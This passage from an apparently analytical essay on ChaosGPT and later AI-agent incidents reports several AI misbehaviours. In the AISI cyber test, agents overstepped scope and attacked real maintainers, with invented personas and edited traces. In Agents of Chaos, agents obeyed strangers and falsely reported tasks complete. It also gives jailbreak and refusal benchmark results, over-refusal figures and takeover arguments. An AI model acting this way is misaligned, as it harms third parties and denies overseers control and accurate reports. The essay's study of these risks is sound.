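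Individual attempts in the worm test often failed, but the worm succeeded because every copy kept trying and no single failure could stop the rest. This is the compounding calculation in reverse. If one attempt on a machine works only 8% of the time, the chance that at least one of thirty independent attempts works is 1 − 0.92³⁰, or about 92%. Repetition makes an unreliable agent dangerous wherever a failed attempt has little consequence and success is easy to recognize.

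Because the network was isolated, it is unclear how a worm like this would do against companies that watch for intruders, fix known weaknesses and disconnect infected machines. People have written ordinary worms for decades, and these sometimes get through the same defences.

### Which limits remain

Agents now have less trouble with memory and errors, and they also depend less on one company's model. An agent running on a small downloaded model doesn't need a key that a company could cancel. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. For now, an operator who wants the strongest model still has to rent it from a company that can look at the requests.

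Money partly limits what agents can do. Hacking agents can save a lot of it by using other people's computers and credentials, but neither hackerbot-claw nor OpenAI's agents covered their own costs. Somebody still has to start an agent and, in most cases, keep it running. A worm that copies its own model could in principle keep running after its operator lost interest, which ChaosGPT could not do.

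Agents' physical access has changed least. An agent can reach poorly defended systems on the internet and write to people asking them to do things, but it cannot pick up an object. The materials for weapons that could kill on a very large scale are mostly locked up, guarded or sold by wary suppliers.

None of these tests measures the ability to destroy humanity, and it is hard to see how any could. Researchers measure parts of that ability, such as hacking or self-copying, in settings where failure harms nobody. METR's scale rates tasks by how long they take human experts, which is impossible for a task no one has ever completed. Estimates of the risk have to rest on arguments about how these abilities might combine, and on how often models comply with requests to cause harm.

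## Whether AI models obey destructive instructions

Some current models would probably refuse ChaosGPT's five goals, and others would probably go along with them. This is partly a guess, because nobody has published a test of this. In several similar tests, though, models carried out attacks even though they labeled those attacks harmful when asked about them.

### One harmful request and a long harmful task

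A model asked to write a fake email from a bank can recognize the harm from that one message and refuse, but an agent's task often reaches the model in pieces. If an operator wants to slip malicious code into a software project, the agent has to find out who maintains the project, open an account, read earlier changes, write a patch and answer a reviewer. Programmers do all of this every day, and a model that refused these steps would be useless to them. The harm is in the patch and the purpose, and the model can judge the purpose only if the scaffold includes it in the prompt.

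AutoGPT repeated the operator's goals on every turn, so ChaosGPT's main model had a new chance to refuse each time. A model with an independent 5% chance of refusing on each turn would refuse at least once in 50 turns about 92% of the time. Real refusals are probably far from independent, because the record of earlier turns shows that the model has already cooperated. Only ChaosGPT's sub-agent is known to have refused anything.

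The main model also had little to refuse. Its searches were harmless, and a careful model would clearly have withheld only the threatening tweets.

### AgentHarm, the 2024 baseline

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks for agents, ten in each of eleven categories such as fraud, harassment and terrorism. Variants with more or less detail bring the total to 440. One task told the agent to find somebody on the dark web who makes fake passports and order one by email. The tools were simulated, so the "dark web" was a short script that returned invented addresses, and no email was actually sent.

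A program checked whether the agent had used the right tools, in the right order and with the right details, and gave partial credit. This produced a harm score, roughly how much of the harmful work the agent finished. Another language model checked the whole run for refusals, since some came only after the agent had used several tools.

The researchers tested fifteen models. These are some of the results when they simply gave the agent the job:

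| Model | Jobs refused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% |

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B refused most often, at 88.3%. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggested that training a model to refuse in a chat may not fully carry over to agents. The developers' training choices also seem to have mattered a great deal, since Llama's refusal rate was 87 percentage points higher than Mistral's on the same tasks.

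A generic jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to override refusals, cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate to 16.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's to 3.5%. Claude still did the harmful jobs it accepted about as well as harmless versions of the same jobs, scoring 81.9% against 82%. A plain instruction to refuse harmful requests raised GPT-4o's refusal rate to 82.6%, but a hostile operator would be unlikely to include that instruction.

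AgentHarm's tasks are short and its tools are fake, so it measures a model's willingness to follow harmful instructions much better than its ability to carry them out. An order to destroy humanity is also vaguer than an order to get a forged passport, and a model could more easily take it for fiction. A model's AgentHarm score is therefore only a rough guide to how it would respond to ChaosGPT's goals.

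### Refusal rates of newer models

Those models are all at least two years old, but refusal rates still vary widely. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models with prompts about biological research, collecting 180 answers from each model per version of the test. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6%, and Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6%. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from China, never refused.

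Amazon's Nova Pro, which people can use only through Amazon, refused just 0.6% of prompts, so low refusal rates are not limited to downloadable models. One alternative framing of the prompts raised Nova Pro's refusal rate to 86.7% and DeepSeek R1's to 31.1%, so a single figure for a permissive model can mislead.

Opus 4.7's 97.2% isn't simply a good result either, because the model refused 91.7% of the prompts the test's designers classed as benign. More cautious models aren't reliably safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models and finds almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones. One small Llama model refused to make a website featuring "debatable content".

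Refusal counts also miss harm that an agent does while completing a job. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents with two automatic checks, one for whether the agent completed the task and one for whether a particular harm occurred. Leading agents completed over 95% of the tasks on average but struggled to do so without causing the harm.

### Villains' lines and villains' actions

A language model that agrees to play a villain can satisfy the request by writing what a villain would say. Its training text contains many villains' speeches and presumably far fewer accurate accounts of what villains do. To act on a threat, the model must also choose a command that advances it, and ChaosGPT's commands could do little more than search, save files and perhaps tweet. The same reply can therefore contain a threat and a harmless command.

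Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to score the two separately in *Can LLMs Threaten Human Survival?*. They built 2,138 samples, half in English and half in Chinese, that place an AI assistant in conflict with people, for example because it is seeking revenge or trying to escape control. The test deliberately bypasses the models' safeguards, so it measures what models write after the safeguards fail rather than how often they fail.

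Another language model, which the researchers had calibrated against human judgements, gave each answer two scores. One was for hostility towards people. The other was for real-world threat, which is zero for mere attitude and rises when the answer includes specific actions that could do severe harm. Hostility came out higher for all ten models, even when their instructions told them to be faithful assistants. On the English samples, out of 100:

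| Model | Hostility | Real-world threat |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66 | 40 |
| Kimi-K2 | 66 | 36 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 56 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 5 |

These are average grades, so DeepSeek's 66 does not mean that 66% of its answers were hostile. The threat scores are probably generous, because the grading rules accept actions that an AI could carry out "now or in the future", so a model could earn points for proposing something no existing agent can do.

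Cui and colleagues also offered the models equal numbers of made-up tools for protecting humans and for destroying them, and the models showed a strong tendency to choose the destructive ones. They could have called no tool at all, and often did so when given ordinary harmful prompts. The test doesn't show that a model could overcome obstacles to cause harm, since it only had to choose a tool by its label, and a model continuing an angry story will naturally pick a label that fits. Still, the story affected the models' commands as well as their text. A model playing a villain may therefore use a destructive tool if it has one that works, which ChaosGPT never did.

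### Agents that obeyed too readily

An agent can do damage even when its prompt doesn't tell it to act as a villain. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to use them, trick them and try to break them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents belonged to the Bau Lab. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account set up with considerable human help, access to a Discord server and unrestricted use of the command line.

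The worst results came from agents cooperating when they shouldn't have. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and wasted computing resources in loops. In one case, someone pressed an agent to keep a matter confidential. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its own email client. It could then no longer use its email, and the confidential information was still accessible. Agents also reported jobs as complete when the state of the machine showed that they weren't.

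The agents did resist some attempts, such as a request to help fake an email's sender and some efforts to manipulate them. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and one clear example is enough to show that a weakness exists, so their eleven case studies don't show how often an agent would fail in ordinary use.

The researchers also found that the agents rarely pursued a goal on their own. Even when told to act independently, the agents usually asked for detailed instructions. OpenClaw's scheduling was faulty for part of the study, which may explain some of this, but the agents didn't show more initiative after the researchers fixed it. Such an agent might well have responded to a grand, vague order by asking what to do next.

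### The UK AI Security Institute incident

By July 2026, a more capable model was showing too much initiative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents practise hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs in total. The agents had open internet access to download tools. To see the models' full abilities, AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous hacking activity.

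In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such acts, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the acts by Mythos 5 occurred in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was one of 35 runs.

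In the most serious run, Mythos 5 looked up the maintainers of a public software project on GitHub, submitted malicious code and invented several people to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When somebody questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

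Nobody had ordered an attack on these people. The agent's job was to retrieve a protected piece of data from the practice network, and it looked for another way in. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means, which probably encouraged this behavior. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, since the agent also overstepped in runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed that models trained to behave well would not need to be told.

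Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. But AISI could not be certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test, and its first analysis gave mixed results.

### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. Agents on long jobs run out of room for their records, so the scaffold periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and made up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator answered its commands so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they showed the model the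 same summary and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the task. It attacked anyway, and it still attacked in every sample with all 16 edits.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%, but an explicit prohibition clearly worked much better than information about the victim. A person would normally put such an order in the prompt, where it might work better still, rather than in a summary.

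Five other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5) also frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would hurt real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and actions was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. For example, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. Less capable Claude models used these arguments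 less, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers also suggest that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but this is less certain because they had no access to Anthropic's training process.

### Rates across 100 scenarios

To test whether the July attack was a one-off, the same researchers generated 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a tempting target outside the permitted area. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that target and, when a model didn't try, the main obstacle given in its written reasoning.

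| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
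| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros probably mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no workable way to attack, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further. OpenAI's models did attack more with each release, and *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes the same pattern.

Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but their output raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of their behaviour much more often. Mythos 5's output did so in only 2% of runs. The improvement could therefore reflect better conduct, better detection of tests, or both. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its output correctly described the results of its commands as fabricated.

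Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which reports safety tests done before release, rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8 frequently ran out of room for its records and might have done so more often in longer runs.

Attacks like these seem to be rare across a company's testing as a whole. After Claude models broke into real systems in four other incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as severe. Most of those runs presumably gave the model no reason to attack anyone. AISI designed its 100 scenarios to give models a reason to, so its percentages don't describe everyday use.

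### Which safeguards survive a download

The public does not normally have access to models in the form AISI tested. Anthropic's generally available model, Fable 5, comes with classifiers. Mythos 5 does not, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that only invited organisations can use it. Someone who typed ChaosGPT's goals into an ordinary account would face a model trained to refuse, classifiers and a company able to close the account.

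A downloaded model keeps only its refusal training, so how much protection remains depends on the developer. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 were both downloadable, but in the AgentHarm tests Llama refused 88.3% of the malicious tasks and Mistral refused 1.1%. Even strong refusals may not last, since someone had removed them from the model that planned to defraud WIRED's journalist.

AISI rightly notes that its test conditions do not reflect how companies offer their models to the public. They are much closer to those of a person running an open-weight model at home, with open internet access, no classifiers and no monitoring. The strongest downloadable models are weaker than the best hosted ones, which limits what such a person could do for now. Nobody seems to have directly measured how much protection is lost by testing one model on the same agent tasks as a hosted service with all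 its safeguards, as an unmodified download, and as a download with its refusals removed.

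## How the public, developers and companies reacted

Most people who heard of ChaosGPT in April 2023 probably heard of it from a news site, and the headlines were usually more frightening than the articles.

### Press headlines in April 2023

Almost every headline described the agent as if it had wishes. *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To "Destroy Humanity"* (2023), published by the Philippine news site Inquirer on 12 April, credited an anonymous YouTuber with making the bot, but only in its text. On the same day, *Meet ChaosGPT* (Eliaçık, 2023) introduced an "evil cousin of ChatGPT" that planned to rule the world. Other examples were Outlook Business' *After ChatGPT, What Is ChaosGPT, The AI Threatening To Destroy Humanity?* and Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*.

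The articles were often calmer than their headlines. IFLScience's *An AI program is currently trying to destroy humanity* called the agent's efforts "pretty laughable". It described later systems and the people they might influence as a greater concern, and mentioned a Google engineer who had hired a lawyer for the company's chatbot.

BGR's *AI bot tweets out plan to 'eliminate' humanity* (11 April 2023) reassured readers that ChaosGPT had found no AI allies because OpenAI had built protections into Auto-GPT. OpenAI did not build Auto-GPT. Republic World also wrongly treated Auto-GPT as OpenAI's software and cited the New York Post for the claim, which suggests that outlets were copying from one another.

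Vice had already published a more accurate account around 7 April, reporting that the agent's only effect on the world was two tweets and that it could do little more than search Google and post. In a follow-up, Vice told readers that they did "not currently have much to fear", because a language model can write but can't collect weapons. The alarming headlines of 11 and 12 April therefore can't be explained by a lack of better information. Accurate headlines would probably have attracted fewer readers.

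Futurism mocked the agent and wished it better luck next time, but called the experiment "legitimately worrying", mostly because of the human motives behind it. The Decoder left it to readers to decide whether the project was macabre or entertaining.

### Users, fans and a rival bot

A member of AutoGPT's server on the chat platform Discord posted the first video with the comment "This is not funny". Vice's reporter quoted the comment and disagreed, at least for the time being. Many others on the server were clearly joking. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *On AutoGPT*, members streamed their experiments in a voice chat at nearly all hours, and the task they tried most often was making paperclips.

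The most detailed argument among users took place on OpenAI's community forum. The member who started the thread called ChaosGPT a "little gem". Others thought it was clickbait or compared it to Professor Chaos, a hopeless villain in the cartoon *South Park*. Still others said they followed its tweets and found them "pure genius".

One member wanted somebody to shut the agent down immediately, arguing that it could run code it had written and so might break into a country's nuclear weapons systems. They thought even a very small chance of that was too high. They also suspected that the clumsy Tsar Bomba search was a trick to make the agent look harmless. That suspicion can't be tested, because any harmless behaviour would seem to support it.

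The replies made several points:

- OpenAI had tested GPT-4's hacking and found it less efficient than a human professional.
- Passwords protect most critical systems, and the agent had no advantage over an ordinary hacker. It was closer to a troll bot.
- The agent might nevertheless find a newly published software flaw by searching the web, and one as widespread as Log4j, a 2021 flaw in a common logging tool, could be enough.

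The member who wanted a shutdown then asked what would happen when later models were better at hacking. This was a much stronger argument than the one about nuclear weapons. The sceptics were right about ChaosGPT, but by July 2026 OpenAI's agents were breaking into a real company's servers. The member also wrote that the episode had changed their mind about a proposed six-month pause in AI development, which they had not supported before. No one else in these sources reported changing their mind because of ChaosGPT.

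Some sceptics worried more about incompetence than malice. One had asked GPT-3.5 how to remove a car's brake rotor and got instructions to remove the brake lines completely. He expected people who automated work they didn't understand to lose control of it.

None of the replies appears to be an official answer from OpenAI. The person calling for a shutdown did not say who should do it. OpenAI could have cancelled the operator's API key, but the software was free, so anyone with another key could have started the same agent again.

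ChaosGPT also had fans, though it's hard to tell admiration from irony. Know Your Meme collected a TikTok video, set to spooky piano music, about whether humanity should be scared. One forum member joked that people who want to see the world burn would accept the agent as their lord and saviour.

A few people responded with bots of their own. Members of the OpenAI forum discussed how a bot called StoicAI might talk to ChaosGPT. One advised StoicAI's owner to ask ChatGPT instead, since nobody outside could reach ChaosGPT's stored memory. There is no sign that the two bots ever exchanged a message. Another member, who was modifying BabyAGI to run indefinitely, said his version did good things.

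### AutoGPT's developers

Toran Bruce Richards does not appear to have commented publicly on ChaosGPT. Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* reports that he did not respond to an interview request that April, but the article was about agents in general, and he may have been busy. Its reporter also noticed that every tweet announcing a new agent drew replies asking whether it might go rogue, so the worry was not confined to ChaosGPT.

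AutoGPT's warning about continuous mode predates ChaosGPT, since it appears on screen in the operator's video. A LessWrong post from the time, *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster*, reproduces the warning, and the wording in AutoGPT's later user guide is almost identical. The developers changed "authorise" to "authorize" and put "not" in capitals. Continuous mode was off by default both before and after ChaosGPT.

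A warning of this kind helps careful users who don't know the risk, but it doesn't stop an operator who wants chaos. ChaosGPT's operator left the warning in the video, where it added drama.

The team did discuss safety at a conference about six months after AutoGPT's release. In *The Future of Work*, Richards, Naihin and van der Leer (2023) described two ways an agent can cause harm. The first is prompt injection, in which an agent reads a malicious web page and follows instructions hidden in it. In the second, an agent harms its user while trying to help. They gave the example of a different open-source agent that a user had asked to delete one type of file from a single folder. According to the user, it deleted all such files on the laptop.

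Neither description fits an operator with a destructive goal, and ChaosGPT does not appear in the published account of the talk. The team was thinking about customers, and Naihin argued that commercial users would need 100% reliability because one wrongly sent email could lose them a contract. He also thought that agents would eventually need full control of a computer to do everything a person can do on it. That control would also make a hostile operator's agent more dangerous.

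In a 2024 interview, OpenUK's *A Fireside Chat*, Richards said he made AutoGPT open source to give more people access to powerful AI and to keep companies from monopolising it. This is a serious argument, but it means accepting that anyone can type in any goal. The developers could have added a filter for hostile goals, but an operator could have deleted it from the public code in minutes. Refusals by the model or action by the company selling access to it would have been better ways to stop ChaosGPT.

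### OpenAI

OpenAI does not appear to have commented on ChaosGPT. It released a safety statement at about the same time, but *OpenAI's response to backlash* (Bayrak, 2023) links that statement to a call from industry figures to pause work on models like GPT-4, Italy's ban on ChatGPT and a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission.

OpenAI did not change its written rules in response. The change log in its *Usage policies* (2025) lists no changes between 15 February 2023 and 10 January 2024, when OpenAI made the rules clearer and added guidance for particular services. In November 2022, five months before ChaosGPT, OpenAI had stopped requiring developers to register their applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring for violations. ChaosGPT's operator therefore did not have to describe the project to anyone in advance.

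The log covers rules but not enforcement, so OpenAI could have warned the operator or cancelled the key without announcing it. It may also have decided that its existing policies were enough.

### Moltbook in early 2026

The reaction to Moltbook was faster and involved much more prominent people. Landymore's *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans* reports that Bryan Johnson, a technology investor known for trying to avoid ageing, shared a screenshot of the "TOTAL PURGE" manifesto and called it "terrifying". Elon Musk was among those who took the site as a sign that the singularity might already have begun. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow or control. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, called Moltbook the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

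Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the screenshots Karpathy was quoting turned out to be fake, as did other popular ones, including a post in which an agent seemed to publish its owner's credit card details. Several posts about agents wanting to talk in private appear to have been advertisements for commercial services.

Sceptics responded within days. The programmer Simon Willison called most of Moltbook's content "complete slop" and thought the bots were acting out science fiction from their training data, though he had also called the site the most interesting place on the internet. The investor Naval Ravikant mocked it as a "Reverse Turing Test", presumably because people were passing for machines, the opposite of what the Turing test checks for. The technologist Perry Metzger compared it to an inkblot test in which everyone saw what they expected to see.

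Karpathy partly retreated, agreeing that the site was a "dumpster fire" and admitting that he might have overhyped it. He was now concerned about the security of people's data and advised them not to run such software on their own computers. Tech Brew had also found the security flaws more troubling than any talk of destroying humanity.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took Moltbook seriously as the first large collection of agents interacting in the messy real world, and he expected agents to trade with one another and pay people for tasks. His argument holds even if people wrote many of the posts, because it is about what such a network makes possible.

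Moltbook probably frightened people more than ChaosGPT because nobody seemed to have told the agents what to write. The ChaosGPT video opened with its operator's settings and goals, so viewers could see that the hostility came from him. On Moltbook, the hostility looked spontaneous until evidence of human prompting appeared.

### MJ Rathbun and the programmers

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh made people angry at its operator in a way that ChaosGPT had not, because it had harmed a real person who had done nothing to provoke it. When the operator came forward anonymously in February 2026, many programmers discussing the case online rejected the claim that it was a social experiment. Some pointed out that the operator had not kept track of changes to the agent's personality file. Others suspected the operator would have claimed credit by name if the agent had done well.

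Some readers defended the operator's anonymity, arguing that a crowd of angry strangers is not a form of accountability. Readers also disagreed about the personality file. One found nothing sinister in it, while another thought that telling a bot it was not a chatbot amounted to ordering it to impersonate a person.

A few people were more sympathetic to the agent. One argued that people generally approve of calling out hypocrisy, so the agent had followed a human value but misunderstood why Shambaugh rejected its code. On this view, developers need to improve agents' accuracy more than their morals. Others joked that furious posts about rejected code are an old open-source tradition.

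Practical proposals for assigning responsibility included requiring agents to identify the person they act for and holding operators liable for whatever their agents do. One person objected to the liability proposal, arguing that a teenager with a few dollars could not pay for enormous damage. A programmer whose agents had tried, without being asked, to publish software and prepare emails to book editors now gave them no passwords or keys.

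Most of these commenters were anonymous, and few mentioned maintaining a project, so the discussion is weak evidence of what maintainers as a group thought.

### Opinion polls

Some people hoped that ChaosGPT would make the public more concerned about AI. A commenter on *Auto-GPT open sourced disaster* said this could be a "huge win" because the model was still too weak to succeed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* used the episode as an example of the risk from individual bad actors. Polls from 2023 show widespread concern about AI, but they can't show that ChaosGPT caused any of it.

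Futurism's article on ChaosGPT mentioned that about a third of experts believed AI could cause a "nuclear-level" catastrophe. That figure came from a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, taken almost a year before ChaosGPT existed. In it, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults found that 61% believed AI posed risks to humanity, while 22% disagreed. It was taken between 9 and 15 May 2023, five weeks after the first video, but a single poll can't show whether the 61% figure had risen.

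The Pew Research Center's surveys are more useful because they repeat the question of whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In December 2022, 38% of about 11,000 American adults said they were more concerned. In a similar survey in the summer of 2023, 52% did. The increase is far too large to be a sampling error. But those eight months also included the release of GPT-4, the open letter calling for a pause, and a public warning from the heads of leading AI companies that AI could cause human extinction.

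ChaosGPT's direct audience was also tiny compared with the US adult population of roughly 260 million. The first video drew 119,000 views in its first week. Even if each view had come from a different American adult and changed that person's mind, the national figure would have moved by less than 0.05 percentage points. News coverage reached more people, but nobody measured how many or what they concluded.

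Researchers could measure the effect by showing the video to a random half of a sample and something unrelated to the other half, then asking both groups the same questions. A change between polls taken before and after Moltbook would be just as hard to interpret, because the site and OpenClaw became famous in the same weeks.

### Effects on rules and laws

Few rules can be traced to one of these episodes, because the rule must have come after the episode and have a specific link to it, such as a statement by the people who made the rule.

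| Action | Date | Link to an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint asking the US Federal Trade Commission to halt GPT-4 | 30 March 2023 | None; ChaosGPT appeared six days later |
| Twitter suspends ChaosGPT's account | 20 April 2023 | Direct, but it affected one account |
| AutoGPT removes its built-in tweeting command | Version 0.4.0 | No known link; plug-ins could still post tweets |
| OpenAI revises its usage policies | 10 January 2024 | No known link |
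| Amazon changes its rules for outside code contributions | July 2025 | Direct response to the Amazon Q break-in |
| Moltbook cancels every agent's login | Early February 2026 | Response to the exposed database, not the manifesto |

The Center for AI and Digital Policy filed the FTC complaint in the first row, described in O'Melveny's *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* (2023), on the day Richards released AutoGPT. So there was already pressure to regulate OpenAI when ChaosGPT appeared.

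The clearest changes followed security failures that a company could identify and fix. Amazon could replace a credential and restrict who could alter its code. There was no similar fix for an agent that talked like a villain, and companies already had rules and refusal training meant to deal with requests for that behavior.

No law appears to have a documented link to ChaosGPT, Moltbook's manifesto or MJ Rathbun. Legislators may still have had one of them in mind, since a memorable story can influence a vote without being mentioned in the bill.

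## What the episodes show about intent and capability

People disagree about what ChaosGPT showed. Some safety researchers treat it as a warning that somebody will always try the worst thing a new technology allows. Many people who followed it at the time took it as a joke. Others, especially since agents began breaking into real systems, think the important part of each episode is what people chose to do. All three groups agree on most of the facts about ChaosGPT but disagree about what a similar operator could do with a much better agent.

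### A warning that somebody will always try

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside call ChaosGPT "merely a warning" because it could not make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. They expect later agents to have these abilities and some people to want to use them.

When many people have access to something dangerous, the outcome depends on the most reckless or hostile of them, however restrained the others are. The Center for AI Safety called this the "unilateralist's curse" in its newsletter. The term usually describes well-meaning groups. If ten laboratories each decide whether a risky model is safe to publish, the most optimistic one decides for all ten. The newsletter extends the idea to malice. On this view, safety cannot depend on nobody wanting to do harm, because it takes only one person to ask a capable AI to cause severe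 harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues also list people who might release dangerous agents: those who resent losing their jobs to AI, those who already kill strangers for no clear reason, those who believe AI should replace humanity, and those who might grow attached to a chatbot and demand its freedom. The list is plausible, but they also cite an estimate that sociopaths and psychopaths make up about 3% of the population, which would be around 240 million people worldwide. Nearly all of them never try to kill anybody, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many people would want to kill everybody.

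Agents now have, to some degree, two of the three abilities that ChaosGPT lacked. They have hacked real companies and, in tests, copied themselves from machine to machine. The warning has therefore held up on capability, but it is weaker on intent because nobody knows whether ChaosGPT's operator wanted to cause harm.

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) accepts that among eight billion people a handful will almost certainly want to end humanity. It still rates the chance of terrorists succeeding in the near to medium term as extremely low, because their ambition has always far exceeded their ability. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to start an apocalyptic war, sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a machine for causing earthquakes. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people.

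Kallenborn and Ackerman also point out that one person can do much less than a group, and that a group needs a shared belief in destroying the world, which few ideologies provide. They consider the most plausible candidates to be the hope of a better world after this one is destroyed, extreme environmentalism, and a strict form of the view that morality means reducing suffering.

Agents could weaken this protection, because an operator doesn't have to convert a sub-agent to a cause. So far, refusal training has partly filled the role of reluctant accomplices, as when ChaosGPT's sub-agent refused to help. An operator who downloads a model and removes its refusals no longer faces that obstacle. Even then, agents can't yet do most of what Aum attempted.

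### Did ChaosGPT bypass safety filters?

The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT's operator typed in a role and goals, and it describes no jailbreak. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that an open-source project "bypassed the AI's safety filters" to create ChaosGPT. AutoGPT was also the wrong thing to blame, since its developers had built a general tool and had no part in choosing the goals.

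The only attempt to override a safeguard that Futurism describes was the agent's own failed one on its sub-agent.

Saying that ChaosGPT bypassed safety training stretches the word "bypass", since the agent did almost nothing that a filter for dangerous actions could have stopped. One could still argue that any model that accepts the role of a "destructive, power-hungry" AI has evaded its safety training.

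The mistake matters because the obvious response to a defeated safeguard is a stronger safeguard of the same kind. Here the model seems instead to have gone along with a hostile role while doing nothing that was dangerous in itself. To stop this, a company has to judge the purpose of a whole run, and the stated purpose may be a joke.

### Bengio's argument about a public recipe

A more general version of the warning came out in May 2023, about a month after ChaosGPT. Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, does not rest his case on that episode, though he cites AutoGPT as proof that people can turn a language model into a system that pursues goals. Bengio is one of the researchers whose work led to modern AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

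1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine with human-level intelligence is possible.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far more than anybody can.
3. People could give such a system goals, probably in ordinary language.
4. If those goals did not protect human well-being, the system could do catastrophic harm.
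5. Once the recipe for building it was public and the hardware affordable, one or a few people who wanted mass death would be enough.

Steps 1 to 4 concern what is possible. Step 5, which moves from possibility to risk, depends on Bengio's view that hatred, delusion and cruelty do limited damage today because they are fairly rare and because individuals seldom have the means to cause a catastrophe. Building a nuclear bomb, for example, takes enormous capital and expertise, and one bomb destroys a city or a region. A public recipe for a dangerous AI would remove the limit on means without changing people's motives.

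He anticipates the objection that people won't necessarily build something just because they could. He answers that it could happen in several ways, including malice, competition between companies or armies, and mistakes. That is a fair answer if the recipe stays available for long. A harder objection is that governments and companies would also have powerful AI, and probably more computing power than a hostile system. Much then depends on how far the recipe spreads before defences catch up, which can't be determined just by showing what is possible.

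Bengio also wrote that AI was "fortunately not yet" intelligent enough to carry out genocidal instructions. This remains true, although the agents of 2026 are far more capable than the ones he had seen.

### A joke, and a program that writes text

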